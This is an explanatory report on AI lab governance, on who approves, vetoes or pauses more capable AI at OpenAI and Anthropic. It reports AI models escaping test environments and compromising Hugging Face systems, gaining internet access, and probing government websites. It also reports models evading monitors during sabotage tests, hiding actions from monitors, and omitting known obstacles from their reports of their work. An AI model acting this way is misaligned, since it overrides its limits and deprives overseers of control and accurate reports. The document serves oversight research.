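# Who decides whether to build more capable AI when the risk is serious, and what happens when they disagree

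## Which decisions are at stake and who can make them

The companies that build the most advanced AI models repeatedly decide whether to make them more capable. A capability decision is a decision to start, continue, resume or speed up that work, or to let a new model help build its successor. Such a decision becomes contentious when it carries a material safety risk, meaning a risk of severe harm large enough that it could change what the company decides. Experts often disagree about whether such a risk exists and how large it is. What the company does then depends a good deal on who can approve the work, who can block it, and what happens if they cannot agree.

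Suppose a company has just trained a model that writes research code better than most of its staff. The research teams want to use it immediately to design and run experiments. The company's evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, disagree among themselves. Some expect the model to save the researchers a little time and do no harm. Others have watched it work around the limits of its test environment and want another month to test it. Someone has to decide whether the researchers can use the model now or must wait.

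In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to decide whether to let its staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It first held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), which it had never done before. The review went well, and internal use began on 24 February. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic later concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Under the company's procedure, specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then determines how the model changes the company's assessment of risk.

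### Five decisions

The February review considered only whether staff could use the model. A company makes at least five such decisions over a model's life. They need different rules because they differ in what evidence is available, what is lost by waiting and what happens if nobody decides.

Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, so decision-makers rely on forecasts, results from smaller models, and what they know about the security of the computers involved. If they do nothing, the run doesn't start. Once the run is under way, evaluators can test saved versions of the model as it learns, but training continues unless someone stops it. Anthropic renamed the relevant part of its system card, which had referred to release in its heading, explaining that the same assessment also informs whether and how to continue training.

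Resuming after a pause is a separate decision. The company has already found a reason to stop, so the question is whether it has fixed the problem and who may judge that. When OpenAI paused work in the summer of 2026, it reviewed the halted workloads one by one to decide which could safely restart, and it kept its largest planned run on hold after a two-week training pause, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

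The remaining two decisions are whether to use a model inside the company that built it (internal deployment) and whether to make it available to customers (public release). The most consequential internal use is AI research.

### Why power over release is not enough

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the model that staff use can differ from the one that customers get. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also read the company's private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Outsiders can learn about customers' use through sources such as user reports and press coverage, but they learn about internal use only if the company chooses to disclose it.

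A body that controls only release may act after a company has already started using a model internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then decided against general release because of the model's hacking abilities and gave it to a small number of partners. A committee with power only over release could have denied access to those partners too, but staff could have kept using the model inside the company.

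A model can also cause serious harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal test got onto the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that existed only inside the company.

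Whoever controls release has some influence over the earlier stages, since a company that expects a refusal has less reason to pay for training. But that influence weakens as private use of a model becomes more valuable, and Kwon and Casper think the advantage from automating research is already too large for companies to forgo. They describe internal deployment as upstream of release because what a company does with its models in private determines which products exist later, and how soon.

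Approving a model for internal use once is also not enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the February review, in monitored use by staff, because the long tasks that worried the company were hard to reproduce in a short test. Internal models also change constantly, without the version numbers and launch dates that would prompt another review. Somebody therefore needs the authority to withdraw a model from researchers who have come to rely on it.

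### Thresholds and self-improvement

Many companies have published a safety framework to avoid arguing each case from scratch. This is a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and named decision-makers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of them. Most contain capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR examined, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified them. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight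 had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for deployment but none for development, which is the gap described above. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic shifted the emphasis of its policy from thresholds to overall judgements of risk in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

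One threshold that bears directly on capability decisions is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building more capable AI, which then does more of that work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports "early signs" of it in current systems. Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) shows why a modest-sounding speed-up matters. If a company's better methods normally halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months, and AI triples that pace, each halving takes four months. Three halvings then fit into a year, so the same computers can do the work of eight times as many instead of twice as many. Forethought treats this tripling as the danger line and would have companies pause when they observe a doubling of the pace, unless they already have strong protections in place.

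Nobody has settled how close the companies are, and disagreement among evaluators, like that in the opening example, is common. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated research as low, and METR's tests of that model were consistent with that rating. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news story from November, a later METR report found, with many uncertainties, that internal models were roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of progress. That appears to match Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one, though the two figures may use different baselines. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), sharply disputes the company's account of this risk. In August, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found a similar conflict. Anthropic's own measurements showed capabilities growing faster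 since the first Mythos model, while those of the independent research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

### The chain of bodies and their powers

Even when a threshold is precise, people have to run the tests, judge whether the results cross it, and accept the remaining risk. The usual chain of responsibility is as follows, although not every company has every link.

| Body | Its part in the decision | Power it usually holds |
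|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Tests the model and reports the results | Advises |
| Advisory group | Senior staff review the results and propose safeguards | Advises; may approve technical matters |
| Chief executive or named officer | Takes the decision in the ordinary course | Approves, refuses or sets conditions |
| Board committee | A few directors oversee safety | Anything from advice to a veto |
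| Full board | Directs the chief executive and can dismiss them | Approves or vetoes, if it chooses to take up the question |
| Controlling owner or trust | Chooses some or all of the directors | Mostly indirect, through appointments |
| Government | Makes and enforces the law | Mostly conditions and disclosure |

A decision-maker may be required or merely allowed to consult an advisory body, but can ignore its advice in either case. The holder of an approval right has to agree before work can go ahead. The holder of a veto can stop work that would otherwise go ahead. A body may also be able to impose conditions, such as requiring researchers to use the model only on computers without internet access. The difference between an approval right and a veto matters when the body that holds it doesn't act. If a committee never meets, a training run that needs its approval can't start, but a run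 that it can only veto can go ahead.

The same body can decide some matters and only advise on others. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm might come about, but it only makes recommendations about deployment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final deployment decision and accepts any remaining risk. For models that reach its threshold for AI research, Google DeepMind's framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the safety case adequate before large internal deployments as well as external ones.

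Some researchers want to add decision-makers. The 2025 study *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes a dedicated board with final authority over internal deployment. Forethought would require a responsible third party outside the company to sign off on any decision to increase capabilities rapidly.

Governments mostly have a less direct role in these decisions. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to develop or use a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves. Whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define that word. These rules can expose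 a poor decision or penalise a broken promise, but they do not require a company to get government approval before it starts a training run.

Where several people share the power to decide, they can also fail to decide. Such a deadlock takes one of three forms:

- a tied vote: a committee of four splits two to two on whether to resume a paused run
- mutual vetoes: the head of research blocks every plan that includes a delay, and the head of safety blocks every plan that does not
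- a missing quorum, the quorum being the minimum number of members who must take part: a committee of five needs three, but two have a conflict of interest and nobody can reach the third.

Whoever words the motion may decide the outcome of a deadlock, because the effect of a tied vote depends on the question. If four members split two-two on whether to start a training run, it doesn't start, but the same split on whether to stop a run already under way lets it continue.

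### What makes the choice hard

Decision-makers can make a false approval, which allows unsafe work, or a false refusal, which blocks safe work. False refusals do harm, and the Institute for Progress mentions slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. A company can often reverse a refusal the following month, but a false approval may be permanent. Forethought worries that a misaligned model would subtly corrupt the development of its successors, so that they too would be misaligned. When the harms are this uneven, small differences of opinion about the risk can change the decision. If a false approval would do 99 times as much harm as a false refusal, going ahead makes sense only when the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. An evaluator who puts the chance at half a per cent should then vote to approve, and one who puts it at 2 per cent should vote to refuse, even though both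 think the model is almost certainly safe.

The evidence is rarely good enough to tell those two figures apart. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of Anthropic's objective tests that they could no longer measure it, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the latest Claude models say more often than their recent predecessors did that they suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to their behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's finding on its Astra model in August 2026 was only that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

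Everyone along the chain also tends to rely on the same few evaluations, so a flaw in one test can mislead the advisory group, the chief executive and the board together. Their agreement then adds little evidence that the decision is right. Outside testers could provide a second opinion, but their tests do not always come in time. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), some companies said external safety tests came before broad internal deployment, while others said they came partly before it or after it.

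Meanwhile, competitors keep working. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. A company that holds back alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival, which would make its refusal harder to reverse than it looks. Rivals can estimate how many chips a company has but can't easily see how fast its software is improving, and Forethought expects that uncertainty to push companies to rush. Forethought's proposal would let a company exceed its speed limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", so someone inside the company would have to judge how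 cautious the competitor is.

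## A board committee that can halt a model: OpenAI

OpenAI's executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of directors can stop them. The members of this Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the committee keep its powers. The committee can clearly halt a release, but it is much less clear that it can stop a training run or keep a model from the company's own researchers. OpenAI has not published the documents that would show whether it can.

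### From test results to the Foundation's board

OpenAI's specialists are the first to test a model like Astra, which the company slowed in August 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which judged catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems.

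The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior safety staff from different parts of the company. Its members judge whether the model has crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and whether the safeguards are good enough. They can recommend that the company deploy the model, test it further or strengthen its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but the decision at this stage belongs to the leadership under the chief executive, Sam Altman.

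The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, comes next. It sits outside the company's management and can hold a model back even if the leadership has approved it. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The Foundation also appoints all the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. Since October 2025 that business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose.

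The committee sits below the Foundation's full board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024. It could presumably rewrite that consent, but the Foundation has to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change.

### The committee's legal powers

OpenAI's first reorganisation plan, in December 2024, would have left the charity with no more say over safety than a minority shareholder has. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, objected to parts of the plan and negotiated for months. As a result, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained parallel commitments.

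Under the memorandum, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee could, for example, hold back a model that fell below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework if it thought the tests were too short.

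The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. This may be a stronger power than halting a release, since the company could not go ahead if the committee did nothing. But "effective" could mean either that the company must obtain a formal yes, or only that the committee can in practice prevent whatever it objects to.

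A further commitment limits the reasons directors can act on. In safety and security matters, the corporation's directors and the members of the SSC must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who fears that a month's delay will send customers to Anthropic can't count the lost sales, but could still argue that the delay would harm the mission by helping a less careful competitor. The rule applies only to directors and committee members, although executives make the first decision and Altman is the only executive on the board.

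The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the corporation's. Kolter can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives the same information as its directors, including any extra safety information they get. Kolter would not learn through this right about a problem that executives kept from the corporation's board.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks these commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that they could also step in if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's original plan, is a campaign by lawyers and policy staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI.

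### Does the power reach training and internal use?

The clause on halting refers only to "release". Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions training runs or internal use of models. Still, there are good reasons to think the committee's power extends to both.

The memorandum quotes one passage of the 2024 board consent, which puts the committee in charge of overseeing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development would normally include training. The approval right covers actions relating to safety and security in this sense, and it is hard to see how restarting a run that the company had paused for safety reasons would fall outside it. The power to require "mitigation measures" is also open-ended. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI".

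The same passages can also be read as giving the committee a narrower power. "Up to and including" can mean that halting a release is the most the committee can do. Overseeing "processes and practices" can mean checking how the company works in general, without approving each training run. On this reading, the committee could tell OpenAI to isolate its research computers better, but could not order it to stop training a particular model. In practice the difference might be small, because a demanding enough condition would delay the run anyway.

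The broader reading fits the approval right better, but two unpublished documents could contradict it. The public has seen only the passage of the board consent that appears in the memorandum, and OpenAI had to give its contract with the Foundation only to California's attorney general. Under the memorandum, the approval right should also be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, but OpenAI has not explained what that practice was.

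The memorandum also does not give the committee's size, its quorum or the majority needed to halt a model, and it has no provision for a tie. If the committee had split evenly over Astra, an outsider could not have worked out whether OpenAI was free to release it.

A committee with power only over releases would have had no authority over the model behind most of the attack in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

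OpenAI's management has its own controls at these earlier stages. The Preparedness Framework already covered models used internally, and OpenAI added more controls after the incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models must now pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents, and only some staff get access at first.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to problems during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping by default is unusual in this field, and sensible when a model may be attacking something. The post does not specify who can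 allow the work to resume.

### Delays the committee has asked for

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions a model was delayed because the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

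This is evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. It also bears on whether the company has to wait for approval. If a request for data can delay a release, OpenAI evidently does not ordinarily release models before the committee finishes its final review. The committee can therefore delay a release by requesting data, without holding a vote.

However, Kolter did not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. He also described requests that the company agreed to. OpenAI's executives may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that they could easily accept. Nobody has described a case in which the leadership wanted to go ahead, the committee refused, and the refusal held. Kolter testified two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so his testimony does not cover the decisions that followed.

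### Pauses and releases, August to November 2026

OpenAI made at least eight major decisions about its most capable models in the four months after the incident became public. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to deploy.

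On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated the next day. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. On 18 August the company disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run was still on hold.

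It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Part of the evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none.

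OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, despite some findings that weighed against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. Careful reviewers could have disagreed about whether Astra was ready, so it matters who the reviewers were.

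On 2 September, the day before the release, an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported. OpenAI later gave this as the reason for a second training pause. It announced the pause on about 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By that count, it began on about 20 September, more than two weeks after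 the research model got online and several days before the announcement.

During this pause, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although it sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Jain said on 28 September that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to exceed its instructions. The Associated Press (2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

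Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways onto the internet, which the company said it had fixed. It also barred internet access for the models in training. OpenAI disclosed this to the public on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

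OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement, the category closest to recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's public explanations do not settle whether the new model was still better than GPT-6.1 in this respect or the company weighed the fault differently.

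The following people or channels spoke for OpenAI on each occasion.

| Decision | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|
| 7 August: pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | Company post |
| 18 August: discloses two-week training pause; largest run still on hold | Sam Altman on X, and a company post |
| 28 August: restarts the largest run | Company post on 1 September |
| 3 September: releases GPT-6 Astra | Company post |
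| About 20 September: pauses training again | Company statement, about 25 September |
| 28 September: withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| 1 October: resumes training | Company post on 23 October |
| 17 November: releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Company post |

OpenAI did not publicly name the person or body that made the decision in any of these cases. Altman wrote that "we have paused" some training, and Jain explained a decision without claiming to have made it. The company's posts about the four decisions up to 3 September do not mention the SSC, and neither do the Associated Press, Reuters and Bloomberg reports on the later decisions.

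The committee may still have taken part. Kolter's testimony suggests that it reviews major models before release, so it probably considered GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no similar evidence that it considered the restarts on 28 August and 1 October, which are the capability decisions in the list. The only role OpenAI has disclosed for the committee in this period is overseeing the Hugging Face incident investigation, which began after the harm was done. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee's members about the earlier warnings inside the company.

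### Criticisms and OpenAI's answers

In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain accepted that the committee had used its power to delay releases. Its main concern was whether the committee was independent enough and well enough equipped to use that power when it mattered.

At the time, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the corporation's. If a dispute between the committee and the company had gone to the Foundation's board, nearly everyone hearing it would also have been a director of the company. OpenAI had promised that by late October a second director would serve only the Foundation. In July it had instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreements require directors with both roles to take annual training on their separate duties, but the committee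 would still have no independent board to appeal to.

The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, which appears to fulfil the promise. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Christiano joins the SSC as its second member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board, and can observe that board's meetings but not vote. The Foundation said in its announcement that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

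The appointment does less to ease the committee's workload. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That description fits poorly with a structure in which the Foundation is supposed to check the corporation, though it may be accurate about who does the daily work. The Foundation could ask for more help, because the memorandum requires the corporation to supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

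The Foundation also has a financial interest in speed. It owned about 26 per cent of the corporation after the reorganisation and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The duty to consider only the mission is meant to prevent that. But the Foundation spends its money on charitable work that serves the mission, so a director could sincerely come to see a higher share price as good for humanity.

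Other criticisms concern the rules that the committee and the executives follow. OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. That version predates the reorganisation and does not reflect the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. It also lacks specific safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its protections "at the moment of need". OpenAI replied in its 18 August post that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published, and in November OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 against the same High and Critical levels.

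In May 2026 OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. It omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys outside the company. It says OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests, whereas the Preparedness Framework provides for work with third parties. OpenAI (2026) had already said, when it published the document, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law.

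This answers the charge that OpenAI had replaced its stricter rules, but not the concern about enforcement. California can penalise the company for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework. But the promises that matter most for capability decisions, on halting development and on internal use, are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change by itself. It can also change its broader 2026 commitment to slow or stop work on any system it cannot adequately safeguard. The SSC could hold the company to these promises if its approval right covers them.

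OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty about the committee by describing the committee's work. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September. The campaigners asked OpenAI to disclose in that report the wording of the committee's approval right, the committee's budget and staff, each time it had delayed a model, and what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

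## Sign-off by officers, board and trust: Anthropic and other companies

At OpenAI, a committee of directors can stop a release that the executives have approved. Anthropic normally leaves the decision to two executives, who must both approve a written account of the risks. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing.

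In this form of layered sign-off, named people must each approve the same written case. Unlike in a committee vote, a single refusal blocks approval. The process also leaves a record of what each person knew when they signed. As with shared evaluations, though, an error in the document can mislead everyone who signs it, especially if each person assumes someone else has checked the details.

### Who approves what at Anthropic

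Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out the company's sign-off procedure. Specialists at the company draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak points in it. The report and their comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment can follow. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors to the board.

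| Person or body | Ordinary Risk Report | When marginal risk plays a major role | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | Must approve | Must approve | Approves development and deployment decisions; interprets the policy |
| Chief executive | Must approve | Must approve | Proposes changes to the policy, with the RSO |
| Board | Hears afterwards | Must approve | Approves changes to the policy |
| Trust | Hears afterwards | Must approve | Can require an outside review; approves the choice of reviewers |

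The RSO's power covers development as well as deployment. OpenAI's agreement with California is less clear on this point because it mentions halting only releases. But Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. It gives the "ultimate determination" to both of them, so either could presumably block a decision by refusing to sign. The RSO is also an employee, and the policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO. It also does not give the RSO a way to take a dispute with the chief executive to the board.

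The timing of the reports limits what the board and the Trust can do. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the policy does not require a new one before a training run starts or before staff begin using a model. If staff start using an important model between reports, Anthropic must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The RSO should have approved the model's use by then, but the board and the Trust may be considering a report on a model that researchers have already been using for weeks.

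### What a Risk Report contains

A Risk Report describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards in place. It estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also covers any lapses in the safeguards since the previous report and any missed targets in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

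The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows what the two executives have to judge. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have kept hidden, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. If they do have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. There is no fixed standard for deciding whether an argument like this is strong enough. A signatory who doubts the claim about unknown misalignment has to rely more on the safeguards, and Anthropic is less confident about those.

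The August report also disclosed a failure that was missing from the previous one. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The failure involved about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations, according to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news story. A setting intended only for staff had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have exposed the problem. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but it said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist. The February report did not include these platforms as a source of risk, so extra signatures on it would probably have made no difference.

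Anthropic also asked one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the August report, and gave it access to internal documents. The model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

### When outsiders must review the case

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much.

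The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and publish their comments, but they cannot block anything. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the board could decide before the reviewers have finished. Under the policy, the company will try to work towards having the review completed before the board decides.

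The threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is running at double its normal pace, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

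In July Anthropic narrowed the second test. The threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic argued that there would then be less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The company can thus redefine the conditions for an outside review, but only with the board's approval and after consulting the Trust.

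Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that it had met the threshold. In its stock market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

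Outside experts had already questioned the company's earlier answer. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the models seemed to have crossed it, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

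It is unclear whether the November decision requires an outside review. The rule applies to a report that covers a model over the threshold, but Anthropic's decision was about its pace of research and future models, so the company could argue that no such report exists yet. The Trust could settle the matter by asking for a review, which it has had the power to do since April (Anthropic, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

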